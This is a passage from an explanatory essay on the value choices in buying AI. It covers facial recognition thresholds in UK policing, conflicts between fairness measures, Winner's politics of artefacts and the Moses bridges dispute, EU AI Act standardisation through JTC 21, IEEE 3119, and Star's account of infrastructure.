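British police have disagreed over where to set such a threshold. Detectives can compare a picture of an unknown suspect with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database, using software that the Home office, the interior ministry, bought from Cognitec. The software returns photographs whose similarity to the picture is above a threshold. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the order a month later, after forces complained about getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a possible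 match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

That fall doesn't show how many good leads the police lost, because a higher threshold also removes wrong matches. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives a better idea of the trade-off. With a threshold of 0.8, searches for people who were not in the test database produced a match for 0.04% of White subjects, 4.0% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects, including 9.9% of Black women. At 0.9 there were no false matches, but the software found the right person in only 91.9% of searches for people who were in the database, compared with 99.9% with no threshold. The loss may well be greater in real investigations, because the laboratory's pictures were generally good and footage from a shop camera often isn't.

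The Home Office says that a trained operator and then an investigator check every possible match, which implies that a false match does little harm. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, according to documents seen by Wilding and Boffey. But Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a blog post summarising Guardian reporting, reports that police inspectors later found some investigators did not know they had to make further enquiries before acting on a match. If the checks are weaker than the Home Office assumed, false matches do more harm and the threshold should be higher.

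The police chiefs knew about both the bias and the lost leads, so on this evidence they made a value choice knowingly. Other bodies had less chance to consider it. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, complained that nobody had told it about the bias despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. That is closer to secrecy than to relabelling. But the public description of the problem was also bland. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) acknowledged wrong matches for some groups "in a limited set of circumstances", and didn't mention that police had tried a stricter threshold and dropped it.

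### When two kinds of fairness conflict

An agency that has chosen a ratio may still have to decide how to distribute the errors between groups. Chouldechova showed that common standards of fairness can conflict with one another. The paper concerned COMPAS, a US tool for predicting reoffending, but the arithmetic applies to any tool that flags people.

Suppose a fraud tool covers two groups of 1,000 claimants each. The base rate, meaning the share who have committed fraud, is 30% in Group A and 50% in Group B. (Real rates would be far lower, but large numbers are easier to follow.) The vendor has made the tool perform equally well for both groups on two measures. Its precision, the share of flagged people who are fraudulent, is 60% in each group, and it misses 30% of the frauds in each.

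In Group A the tool catches 210 of the 300 frauds. If 60% of its flags are correct, it flags 350 people, of whom 140 are honest. Group A has 700 honest members, so 20% of them face a false accusation. In Group B the tool catches 350 of the 500 frauds and flags about 583 people, of whom 233 are honest. Group B has only 500 honest members, so 47% of them face a false accusation. An honest person in Group B is more than twice as likely to face an investigation, although a flag is equally reliable in both groups.

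Chouldechova's general formula is:

false-positive rate = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − miss rate)

The base rate, precision and miss rate together determine the false-positive rate. All four are calculated from the same counts of people, so better code or more data cannot make them vary independently. If two groups have different base rates, a tool with equal precision for both cannot also have equal miss rates and equal false-positive rates, unless it produces no false positives. A more accurate tool can make the gap smaller, but a developer who has to release an imperfect one must choose which kind of equality to give up.

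The developer could spare more honest people in Group B by letting the tool miss more of that group's fraud. It could keep the precision and miss rates equal across the groups and accept the 47% false-positive rate in Group B. Or it could let precision differ. For both groups to have a false-positive rate of 20% and a miss rate of 30%, precision in Group B would have to rise to about 78%, so a flag would be stronger evidence against someone in Group B than against someone in Group A. The developer could try to achieve this by using a different threshold for each group, but then two people with the same score may be treated differently because of their group.

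The conflict is less severe if the agency will accept rough equality. Chouldechova found that even small differences in precision allow a wide range of error rates. In the example, raising precision in Group B from 60% to 70% would cut its false-positive rate from 47% to 30%, if the developer could do this without missing more frauds. The exception, in which there are no false alarms, occurred in the National Physical Laboratory's later face-matching tests. At a threshold of 0.9, the false-match rate was zero for every group, but the software found the right person for 98% of Asian subjects, 91% of White subjects and 87% of Black subjects. The Home Office says that a replacement algorithm can run at settings with no significant differences between groups, so better engineering may help a good deal.

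The base rates may also be wrong. Chouldechova warns that records of reoffending include only the people the police caught. Benefit records have a similar gap, so if an agency has investigated Group B more often, some of the difference between 30% and 50% may come from its own choices about whom to investigate. Investigating a random sample from each group would give more reliable rates.

A request for proposals that asks only for a tool that is "fair across groups" leaves this choice to the bidders. One vendor could report equal precision and another equal false-positive rates, and both could truthfully claim to meet the requirement. An evaluator whose scorecard has one line for fairness might give them the same points, although honest people in Group B would have good reason to prefer the second tool.

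## Whether technical objects carry politics

A buyer can ask for a different error threshold, but other features of a product are harder to change after delivery, such as what the model learned to predict or which records the software keeps. Scholars in science and technology studies (STS), the field that examines how technology and society shape each other, have debated for decades whether such features can amount to political decisions.

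### Two claims in one essay

Much of the argument goes back to the political theorist Langdon Winner's essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, published in Daedalus in 1980. Winner used "politics" to mean arrangements of power and authority among people, and what people do within those arrangements. The essay makes two claims that are easy to confuse.

One way technical objects can carry politics is that the design of a device, or the decision to introduce it, can settle a dispute in a community. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick's reaper factory in Chicago spent an estimated $500,000 on pneumatic moulding machines. The machines made worse castings than the skilled moulders had, at a higher cost, and the company abandoned them after three years. By then the company had broken the moulders' union, which was McCormick's reason for buying the machines, according to the account Winner followed.

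The other claim is that some technologies require, or at least strongly favour, a particular form of authority, however they are designed. Winner's plainest case is the atomic bomb, which a state can't safely keep without a strict chain of command. Solar power is a weaker case. Its advocates thought it suited decentralised, democratic communities, but people can use solar panels in other kinds of community too. Winner also asked whether the required authority extends beyond the technology itself. A nuclear power station needs discipline in its control room, but it is harder to say whether guarding its fuel also requires more policing of the public.

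A buyer who objects to how a design settles a dispute can look for a different design, but if the objection is to a form of authority that the technology itself requires, the only remedy is not to buy it.

### The tomato harvester

Winner's most useful example for procurement, the mechanical tomato harvester, involves no ill will. From the late 1940s, researchers at the University of California developed a machine that cuts tomato plants and shakes off the fruit. Plant breeders supplied tougher, less tasty tomatoes that could survive it. The harvester cut costs by about $5 to $7 a ton compared with picking by hand, but each machine cost more than $50,000, which only large growers could afford. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, although the state was producing more tomatoes. By the late 1970s, an estimated 32,000 jobs had been lost.

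The researchers wanted to harvest tomatoes cheaply, and they succeeded. The gains went mainly to people who already had land and capital. Winner did not think anybody had plotted this, but he wrote of such cases that "the technological deck has been stacked long in advance". Lawyers for farmworkers sued the university for spending public money on research that helped a few private interests. The university replied that accepting their reasoning would end all research with a practical use.

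The figures don't isolate the effect of the machine. In 1964 the US government ended the bracero programme, which had supplied growers with seasonal workers from Mexico, and this gave growers a strong reason to mechanise regardless of what the university had invented. Still, a smaller and cheaper harvester might have kept more small farms in business, and a specification that covered only cost per ton gave the engineers no reason to try to design one. The imaginary city's requirement to catch 80% of fraud had the same kind of gap.

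### The bridges of Long Island

The essay is best known for another example, the 200 or so low overpasses that Robert Moses built across the parkways of Long Island. Moses directed much of New York's public building from the 1920s to the 1960s, and the parkways were landscaped roads that took drivers to places such as Jones Beach. Following Robert Caro's 1974 biography, Winner wrote that Moses had made the overpasses too low for buses in order to keep out poor and Black New Yorkers, who depended on public transport.

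In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, Joerges (1999) traced the story to two conversations that Caro reported. Sidney Shapiro, one of Moses's engineers, said that Moses had told him to build the bridges low. Lee Koppelman, a regional planner, inferred Moses's motive from the bridges' height. He recalled noticing a low bridge as he drove, buying a yardstick and measuring the next one at eleven feet at the kerb.

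Joerges argued that US park authorities barred buses and lorries from parkways almost everywhere, so Moses could hardly have admitted buses. Higher bridges would also have cost much more, and people without cars could reach the beaches by other routes. Joerges still called Moses an "undemocratic scoundrel" and noted that he had vetoed a railway branch to Jones Beach.

Woolgar and Cooper (1999), in *Do artefacts have ambivalence?*, replied in the same issue. They reproduced a bus timetable, and according to Berry (2015), writing on a mailing list for historians of computing, they had discussed publishing it on its own as "the shortest definitive refutation ever published". But they didn't think the timetable or anything else would settle the matter. They called the story an urban legend, which changes as people retell it and can't be ended by debunking. The timetable is weak evidence in any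 case, since it can show only that buses reached the beach by some road when it was issued.

Later evidence is mixed. History News Network's *Fact Check*, which reprints parts of a Washington Post investigation, quotes the historian Kenneth Jackson as saying that Caro was wrong and that the landscape architect in charge of the bridges had attributed their height to cost. Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning who had doubted the story, compared 20 original bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the period. The Southern State bridges were substantially lower, and Campanella concluded that Shapiro had probably told the truth.

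The measurements count against Joerges's view that Moses did nothing unusual, at least on height. They don't prove the motive, because low bridges also cost less to build. The ban on buses doesn't rule the motive out either, because a later commissioner could lift the ban with a signature but would have to pay to rebuild 200 bridges. Ein Habar (2023), in *Path Dependence*, argues that the parkways still keep buses out a century later, and that the law followed the physical constraint. That reverses the order given by one of Joerges's correspondents, who dated the ban on commercial traffic to the nineteenth century.

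### If the story is wrong

Winner (2020) keeps the story in the preface to *The whale and the reactor*, saying that it can prompt people to look for other cases "whatever one thinks of Robert Moses's bridges". The preface puts the bridges over the Long Island Expressway, a separate road that Moses built alongside the parkways, so Woolgar and Cooper were right that the story changes as people retell it.

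Without the bridge story, Winner loses a vivid example of covert intent, but he can still claim that designs can settle disputes. The harvester example supports that claim regardless of anyone's motives. *The Public Thing*, an essay on the politics of artefacts, accepts that the bridge story is false and still holds that objects can have political consequences, intended or not. A road that buses can't use is less useful to people without cars, whether the builder was motivated by prejudice, cost or appearance.

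Koppelman's reasoning is harder to defend. If an auditor finds that a ranking tool flags too many honest claimants with foreign surnames, the finding is serious, but it isn't evidence that the vendor wanted that result. Joerges's point about other routes also matters, because the harm an object does depends on what surrounds it. A false flag harms a household less if the city keeps paying the benefit while an investigator checks the claim.

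Joerges also had a more general objection, which would stand even if Caro were right about Moses. Joerges (1999), in *Scams Cannot be Busted*, explains that the purpose was to question whether any object has power because of its form, not simply to prove Winner wrong about the bridges. On this view, the power belongs to whoever has the right to decide how people may use the object. This is persuasive for a locked gate, which matters less than who holds the key, but less so for a low bridge, which blocks a tall vehicle even if the driver has permission to use the road. In April 2018, a coach carrying teenagers hit an overpass on the Southern State Parkway, injuring dozens of people.

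An object can also have political effects without anyone relabelling a value choice as technical. Winner's 2020 preface gives the example of the long walls connecting Athens to its port. The Spartans saw at once that the walls would shift the balance of power, and demanded that the Athenians remove them. McCormick's moulders presumably understood the political effects of the new machines just as well.

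### Giving tasks to objects and people

A more practical way to examine a design is to list the tasks it leaves to each person. Madeleine Akrich's *The De-Scription of Technical Objects* (1992) uses the word "script" for the assumptions designers build into an object about who will use it and what those people will know and do. One of Akrich's examples is a solar lighting kit that a French agency developed for use in Africa. To stop users from damaging it, the designers gave it non-standard plugs and fixed-length wires, which also made it hard for users to adapt the kit to a room or replace a part from a local shop. The designers had in effect reserved repairs for specialists, who might be far away.

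In Bruno Latour's example of a door closer, the owner of a building can pay a porter to shut the door or install a spring to do it. Latour calls the second option delegating the work to an object. The spring saves the porter's wages, but everyone who comes in has to push against it. The owner may only have wanted to keep out the draught, but Latour observes, in a passage that Joerges quotes, that such doors discriminate against very small people, very old people and anyone carrying packages.

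Before the imaginary city bought its ranking tool, its investigators decided which claims to open. Now the software does most of that work, and the investigators work down a list. A flagged household has to find old payslips and answer a letter by a deadline. Nobody is assigned to check how often the list is wrong. A project manager could have written out these duties before the city asked for bids, and a caseworker would probably have noticed the missing one. People do not always follow the script. An experienced investigator may skip a flagged claim because she knows the family and the reason for the overpayment, but she can do this only if her manager doesn't measure her by how many flags she clears.

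### Choosing before the effects are known

Winner argued that people have by far the most freedom to choose when they first introduce a technology. Afterwards they invest money in it, build equipment around it and form habits, until the original flexibility is practically gone. He therefore compared new technologies to laws that set a framework for later generations, and thought they deserved similar care.

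David Collingridge described the difficulty with this advice, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology*, published the same year. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its harms. By the time the harms are clear, change has become slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission of the 1900s thought the worst problem with motor cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

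A city that buys AI faces this dilemma on a smaller scale. It has the most bargaining power just before it signs, when the vendor still wants the sale and investigators don't yet rely on the tool's list. But that is also when it knows least about whom the tool will wrongly flag. If staff wait for evidence, it may arrive at about the time the contract prevents them from acting on it.

The dilemma is milder for most buyers than for inventors. A city buying a ranking tool that many others already use can ask them what happened, if some of them kept records. Procurement also forces an organisation to ask what a product should do, a question people seldom ask otherwise. In their introduction to *Shaping Technology/Building Society*, the volume in which Akrich's essay appeared, Bijker and Law remark that we rarely ask about the design decisions behind the things we use, and that daily life would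 stall if we did.

Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions whose mistakes are quick to discover and easy to correct. For the city, this might mean a short first contract and a few months in which investigators also check some claims the tool did not flag. This would take staff time and perhaps raise the price. Collingridge's argument also makes it easy to overlook that a setting anyone can quickly correct can be quietly undone. If the council decides after long debate to limit wrongful investigations, it may want that limit to be hard to change.

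### Whether a configurable model carries politics

Winner was writing about steel and concrete. Software can seem to escape his argument because its users can configure it, so the product may appear neutral and only its configuration political. Alder County and Birch County, for example, could run the same ranking tool at different thresholds and treat their residents quite differently. The same general-purpose model can help a tenants' group draft appeals and a landlord draft eviction notices.

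But buyers can configure only what the vendor has made configurable. The imaginary city can set its threshold anywhere, and the tool still won't find the households that the city underpays, because the developer trained it to predict overpayments. A buyer can tell whether a value choice lies in the configuration or in the product by asking whether any setting it controls would change the result. The threshold is a configuration choice, although Birch's experience suggests that many buyers will keep the default. The city chose the target variable when it picked the product, whether or not anyone noticed. For a general-purpose model, the system prompt can set the task and the tone, but it might not override a refusal that comes from the model's training.

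The answer also differs for the city and the vendor, and Joerges's emphasis on control is most useful here. The vendor can often change what the city cannot. In the imaginary city, the vendor needed no one's agreement to retrain the model and reorder the list, whereas nobody could have raised Moses's bridges overnight. Winner's account of shrinking choice therefore needs amending for software that a vendor continues to control, because the buyer's freedom shrinks while the vendor keeps most of its freedom.

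The claim that some technologies require a form of authority is harder to apply to AI. Training a frontier model takes money and computing power that few organisations have, which favours large developers. But the developer need not stay in charge after the sale. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so a public body can run the model on its own machines and decide when to change it. This takes skills that many cities depend on vendors to provide. In Winner's terms, AI is strongly compatible with control by vendors but does not require it.

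Winner also warned that people who run large technical systems tend to defend their authority as a practical necessity, until other moral reasons start to look irrelevant. A vendor might tell the city that every customer has to take every update. This may well be true for a security patch. When an update reorders the households, the city can ask what would stop working if it kept the old version for a year. If the only problem is that supporting two versions costs the vendor more, the requirement is commercial, and the city can decide whether control over the ranking is worth the extra money.

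## How standards settle value questions

A city that cannot judge each of a vendor's design choices can ask for a product that meets a standard. In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star describe a standard as a set of agreed rules for making things, which several communities follow so that their work fits together at a distance. A bolt from one factory fits a nut from another because both factories followed the same rules, and the mechanic who joins them doesn't need to know why the thread has that pitch. A city that buys a fraud tool by reference to a standard may not know the reasons behind the rules either, though those reasons matter more for a fraud tool than for a bolt.

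### Categories, measures and pass marks

A standard for benefit-fraud tools would have to define a wrongful flag, say as a flagged claim on which an investigator finds no overpayment. It would prescribe a test, such as running the tool on 10,000 claims that agencies have already investigated. It would also need a pass mark, perhaps wrongly flagging no more than 5% of honest claimants.

People could argue about the definition, the test and the pass mark. The definition and the test have the same flaws as the records the city's tool learned from, since they count innocent mistakes as rightly flagged and leave out people no agency investigated. The 5% pass mark would let the imaginary city wrongly flag nearly 1,000 of its 20,000 households. But the city's request for proposals needs only the line "must comply with the standard", and an evaluator can tick a box to confirm it. Any reasons the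 committee had for choosing 5% are in its minutes.

In *Standards: Recipes for Reality* (2011), the sociologist Lawrence Busch describes four types of standard. Some pick a winner, some rank, some divide things into kinds without calling any kind better, and some are filters that pass whatever meets a minimum. A "must comply" line in a tender is a filter, so if both tools comply, one that wrongly flags 1% of honest claimants gains no advantage over one that wrongly flags 4.9%, unless the scorecard rewards the difference elsewhere.

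Bowker and Star's study of the Nursing Interventions Classification shows how much a group can settle by writing a list. Researchers at the University of Iowa compiled a standard vocabulary for what nurses do, so that hospitals could record it. Hospital accounts had often included nursing in the price of a room, which made it nearly invisible. Once an activity was on the list, hospitals could count it, compare it with what other hospitals did and perhaps pay for it. The list even included humour, which nurses may use deliberately to help patients.

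The same records could also help managers monitor nurses and cut whatever looked inessential. A more detailed list offered nurses more recognition but threatened their discretion, so how much detail to include was a value choice. A hospital that later bought software with the list built in would have had little reason to reopen that choice. Bowker and Star write that every standard and category "valorizes some point of view and silences another". They consider this unavoidable and not necessarily bad, but still an ethical choice.

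European procurement law, under Directive 2014/24, lets a public buyer describe what it wants by citing a standard. The buyer must add "or equivalent" so that vendors who achieve the same result another way can still bid.

### From a legal duty to a presumption

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, relies on standards for much of its detail. It classes some AI systems as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to decide whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim those benefits. The provider, usually the vendor, has to meet certain requirements before selling such a system. For example, Article 9 requires the provider to reduce the system's risks until the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable", but the Act doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable.

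In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission explained that EU product laws have divided the work this way since 1985. The laws set out "essential requirements" and leave the technical details to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. For the AI Act, the Commission sent its request in May 2023 to CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, and amended it in 2025. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards, the request covers ten areas, including risk management, dataset quality, human oversight and accuracy.

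CEN and CENELEC gave the drafting to JTC 21, a joint committee they had set up in 2021. Experts apply to join through their national standards body. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers. They attend meetings, explain the law and comment on drafts, but do not write or vote. A finished draft goes to a public enquiry. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) notes that any stakeholder in a member country can comment at this stage, including people outside the national standards body. The national bodies then normally hold a formal vote.

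The Commission next checks the text against the Act and its own request. If satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. A system that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities must treat it as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. According to the Commission's FAQ, this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities.

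A provider may ignore the standard and demonstrate compliance in some other way, but it then has to persuade the authorities without the advantage of having followed it. Most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance, but a provider of certain biometric systems must bring in an outside assessor unless it has applied harmonised standards.

### What the Act leaves to be decided

Several of the Act's requirements contain a word such as "acceptable" or "appropriate" that someone has to turn into a number or a procedure. For a tool that flags benefit claims, they leave questions like these:

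| Requirement in the Act | A question it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Residual risk that is "judged to be acceptable" | How many honest households may lose a payment by mistake each year? |
| A system that people can "effectively" oversee | Must a caseworker read the whole file before suspending a payment, or is it enough to approve the flag? |
| An "appropriate" level of accuracy | Is a missed fraud as bad as a false alarm? |
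| Data that are "sufficiently representative" | Which groups of claimants should the provider test separately? |

An experiment could measure how many wrong flags caseworkers catch in one minute and how many they catch in ten, but it could not determine how many uncaught mistakes are acceptable to save those nine minutes.

Even the definition of risk can decide whose interests count. A wrongly suspended payment, for example, might pose little risk to a vendor's business but a serious one to a tenant. The Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI, would satisfy the Act's rules on quality management. It concluded that the standard was unsuitable, partly because it uses "risk" in a fundamentally different sense. JTC 21's draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, makes the distinction the Act needs. According to the Finnish standards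 body SFS (2026), the draft covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. *AI Risk Management*, the German standards body DIN's page on the draft, adds that it is not for managing risks that organisations face.

According to DIN, the draft standard requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". The legislators left that decision to the standards committee, which, at least in this draft, has passed it on to the vendor.

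The committee had a good reason not to set a single limit. The draft covers providers of AI systems of every kind, and one limit could hardly suit both a tool that sorts job applications and one that helps run a power grid. Requiring providers to write down their criteria also has some value, because the imaginary city's vendor never had to say what rate of wrongful flags it considered tolerable. But a buyer who asks only for compliance with such a standard will learn that the vendor has criteria, not whether the council would accept them. The buyer could ask for the criteria and show them to the council before signing.

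Much of this looks like open delegation. Legislators who write "judged to be acceptable" know that they are leaving the judgement to somebody else, and the Act provides for standards. The Commission describes this delegation less candidly in its FAQ, where it says that standards "translate legal requirements into technical specifications", as if the law already contained the answers. Relabelling is more likely when a city buys the product. Council members who would have debated wrongful suspensions may read that a tool complies with a European standard and assume that experts in Brussels have dealt with the matter, when only the vendor's staff chose a number.

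### Who writes the standards

The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius objected to this arrangement in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), arguing that standards bodies would do the real rule-making. These bodies had little experience with fundamental rights. Few civil society groups had the time to take part, and those that did had no vote. The European Parliament would have no veto over the standards.

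Parliament and the member states can formally object to a standard once the Commission has cited it, but the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. The Commission also says that it may not interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard was properly developed and meets the legal requirements. That limit is sensible if the content is in fact technical. But if two drafts both fit the word "acceptable" and protect claimants to different degrees, the limit leaves the committee to choose between them.

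The membership of that committee is harder to establish. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025, said that industry dominated JTC 21 and that large technology companies had too many of the seats. The Commission responded by citing a questionnaire that the committee's own inclusiveness group had circulated in March 2025. It found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts.

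This is weaker reassurance than it sounds, because the total combines groups with different interests, and a consultant whose clients are technology companies might count as independent. The results are on a platform that requires a login. The Commission has no official figures of its own, and the membership list it can see shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. The committee's code of conduct also forbids participants to reveal one another's affiliations without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes. The public evidence is not enough to confirm a majority for either side.

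The EU recognises and funds four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and workers in standards work. All four follow JTC 21, although the environmental group seems only to monitor it. Small Business Standards leads the working group drafting the standards on risk and quality management, and the consumer body ANEC has experts in every working group. The trade union confederation leads the inclusiveness group. Its EU grant averages €366,000 a year and covers all its standards work, including AI. None of the four specifically represents benefit claimants. Equinet, a network of national equality bodies that also takes part, may come closest.

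Supporters of the system have several good arguments. Someone who has never built a fraud model is unlikely to write a workable test for one, and the Commission points out that companies will be the main users of the standards. The committee works by consensus, so a single large company can't outvote everyone else. A common test would also let buyers compare products, which is hard when each vendor tests on its own data. The public enquiry, though limited, is more than the imaginary city offered its residents. Without a standard, the vendor's engineer might well decide what counts as acceptable, with no consumer group involved.

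The argument from expertise is weaker where experts have no settled practice to write down. Adam Leon Smith writes on his blog that the EU is asking for standards in areas with no state of the art. In those areas, the European standards committee JTC 21 can't rely on what has worked elsewhere, so its members' views about what is reasonable probably count for more.

Experts can also contribute with their employers' names made public. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted JTC 21 to follow rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that this would exclude companies that make AI systems, and with them much of the knowledge the committee needs. That is a fair objection to a ban on conflicts of interest, but publishing affiliations would exclude nobody. The Commission's only response on disclosure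 was that someone would have to assess its effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports no maladministration, and finds that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and does review the substance of their work. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more openness. The law on public access is unsettled. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice recognised an overriding public interest in access to finished harmonised standards. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), a letter to the Commission's president, says the court did not decide whether the same applies to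 minutes, agendas and lists of participants. A claimant would look in those documents for the reasons behind a pass mark.

### Late standards and a moved deadline

JTC 21 has been slow. CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. In October 2025 their technical boards adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an exceptional package of measures. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a standard that did well in its public enquiry could skip the formal vote. They aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

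The law firm CMS reports that the drafts on this fast track concern trustworthiness, datasets and bias, which are among the subjects where values matter most. Critics told the firm that a smaller drafting circle and compressed steps weaken the principle of consensus, while supporters pointed out that the public enquiry remains. But the enquiry is less useful if the committee has little time to act on the replies, and according to ETUC's newsletter, the new calendar strictly limits the time for resolving comments. The shortcuts therefore weaken consensus and public comment, two of the advantages that supporters claim for standards, to deliver the standards sooner.

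By late October 2026 the Official Journal had cited one standard for high-risk systems, EN 18286. It covers the quality management system, which is how a provider organises, documents and checks its own work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says that it gives companies a clearer route to showing that they comply with Article 17 of the Act. The standard doesn't settle how often a vendor's product may be wrong, though it is useful to know that the vendor keeps good records. The other standards were still in development. Finland's public enquiry on the risk management draft ran from 10 May to 9 July, and DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) listing shows a German one from 11 September to 11 November, with copies of the draft on sale from €173.40. That price may discourage a tenants' group from commenting, although some national bodies let people read drafts free during an enquiry.

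The delay in the standards has also changed the law. The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment adopted that July, postponed them. Its preamble lists the late standards and slow preparations by national authorities among the reasons that compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The rules for benefit systems and most other listed uses now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products such as machinery from 2 August 2028. Companies could in principle have complied without standards, but legislators evidently thought it unreasonable to expect this. That supports Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius's view that the real rules come from the standards.

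By October 2026 the Commission had not asked for harmonised standards for general-purpose models. It pointed developers to a voluntary code of practice, which carries no presumption of conformity. US agencies settle many of the corresponding questions in contract clauses.

### A standard for the buyer

The AI Act's standards cover how vendors build and manage a product. IEEE 3119-2025, a voluntary standard from the engineering association IEEE, is for public bodies that buy AI and automated decision systems. It is a process standard, so it sets out steps for the buyer to follow rather than a level of performance for the product to reach. The steps run from defining the problem, through evaluating the vendor and its product, to negotiating and monitoring the contract.

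Each step requires a decision that the imaginary city made by default. To define the problem, the head of benefits would have to say whether the aim was to reduce fraud or to pay every household correctly, and why software was better than hiring two more investigators. Evaluating the vendor separately from the product would give staff a reason to ask who can retrain the model and whether the city would be told beforehand. The product evaluation, which overlaps with an impact assessment, is the natural place to ask how many honest households the tool flags. The city could then write the answers into the contract as limits and reporting duties, and name someone to check them once the tool is in use. Under this process, Vendor B's offer of quarterly figures would probably have earned some points.

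IEEE 3119 leaves the substance of these decisions to the buyer. No international standard could sensibly tell every city how many wrongful investigations to accept for each fraud it catches, and one that tried would take the choice away from the council. The standard also cannot give anyone the authority to choose, because that depends on local law and on how the city delegates its powers. The city could complete every step and still have its IT analyst enter the acceptable error rates. The analyst would at least have to write a number down, and a council member who read the file could ask where it came from.

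## Why infrastructure escapes notice

IEEE 3119 starts with a decision to buy something. But a city can also acquire AI that nobody decided to buy, when a vendor adds it to software that staff already use. Scholars in science and technology studies (STS) would call such software infrastructure, meaning a system that other work depends on and that users seldom notice unless it fails.

### Nine properties

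In the early 1990s, computer scientists built the Worm Community System to help about 1,400 biologists share their research on a tiny worm. *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure* (Star and Ruhleder, 1996) reports on visits to 25 laboratories and interviews with more than 100 of the biologists. Most of them liked the system, but most had not signed on, and many turned to the early web instead.

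Star and Ruhleder concluded that whether something counts as infrastructure depends on who is using it and for what. A household's water supply is infrastructure to someone cooking dinner but not to the plumber working on it, and office email is infrastructure to a caseworker but not to the administrator who keeps it running.

They listed eight properties of infrastructure. Star's 1999 article *The Ethnography of Infrastructure* restated them and added a ninth, the last in this table. eve.gd's *Notes on Susan Leigh Star's 'The Ethnography of Infrastructure'* (2020) summarises the article. The office examples are new.

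| Property | Meaning | Example from office software |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddedness | It sits inside other systems and arrangements | The spelling checker works inside email and the word processor |
| Transparency | People don't have to set it up again for each task | A caseworker opens a letter template without thinking about the program behind it |
| Reach or scope | It extends beyond one event or place | Every department uses the same calendar |
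| Learned as part of membership | Regular users take it for granted, while newcomers have to learn it | A new caseworker asks what the red marker in the inbox means, and soon stops seeing it |
| Links with conventions of practice | It shapes people's habits and also follows them | Staff write case notes that fit the box on the screen |
| Embodiment of standards | It connects to other systems in standard ways | A PDF from a landlord opens on any computer in the building |
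| Built on an installed base | It inherits the strengths and limits of what came before | The new version still has to open letters from 2005 |
| Becomes visible upon breakdown | People notice it when it stops working | The server fails and nobody can send a payment |
| Fixed in modular increments | It changes piece by piece | The vendor updates the calendar in March and the inbox in June |

In procurement law, a purchase is transparent if outsiders can see it. Star and Ruhleder use "transparent" in nearly the opposite sense, to describe a tool that people can use without looking at it.

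AI is easy to overlook when it changes piecemeal, because each update is too small to take to a council. Breakdowns are also an unreliable safeguard, because staff may not notice them. Everyone in the office notices when a server fails, but when an automatic summary leaves out a tenant's illness, the caseworker just finishes the file sooner. The tenant may notice that a payment has stopped, but has no way of tracing this to the summary. Similarly, in Star's example of a staircase, most people climb it without thinking and only the wheelchair user finds it a barrier.

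### Looking at the background on purpose

Geoffrey Bowker's remedy for researchers is "infrastructural inversion", deliberately treating the background as the subject. Star and Ruhleder cite a history of American industry by JoAnne Yates that treats the file folder as a central factor in how management and control changed, where a historian might normally write about managers and inventions.

An observer could sit with a benefits caseworker for a day and write down every point at which a program sorts, hides or suggests something, who chose that setting and who could change it. Star's 1999 article recommends looking for the assumptions built into ordinary things, such as sticking plasters sold as "flesh coloured" that match only white skin. An inbox that sorts messages by urgency might similarly be built on the assumption that anyone in serious trouble will say so in fluent English. Star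 also recommends looking for work that nobody counts. In a benefits office, this could include correcting a program's summaries before using them.

Inversion takes time and has no natural stopping point. Larkin (2013), in *The Politics and Poetics of Infrastructure*, points out that a computer depends on electricity and the electricity industry depends on computers, so identifying "the infrastructure" means choosing what to include and what to ignore. A city makes such a choice when it reviews only its expensive software.

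### Infrastructure that everyone can see

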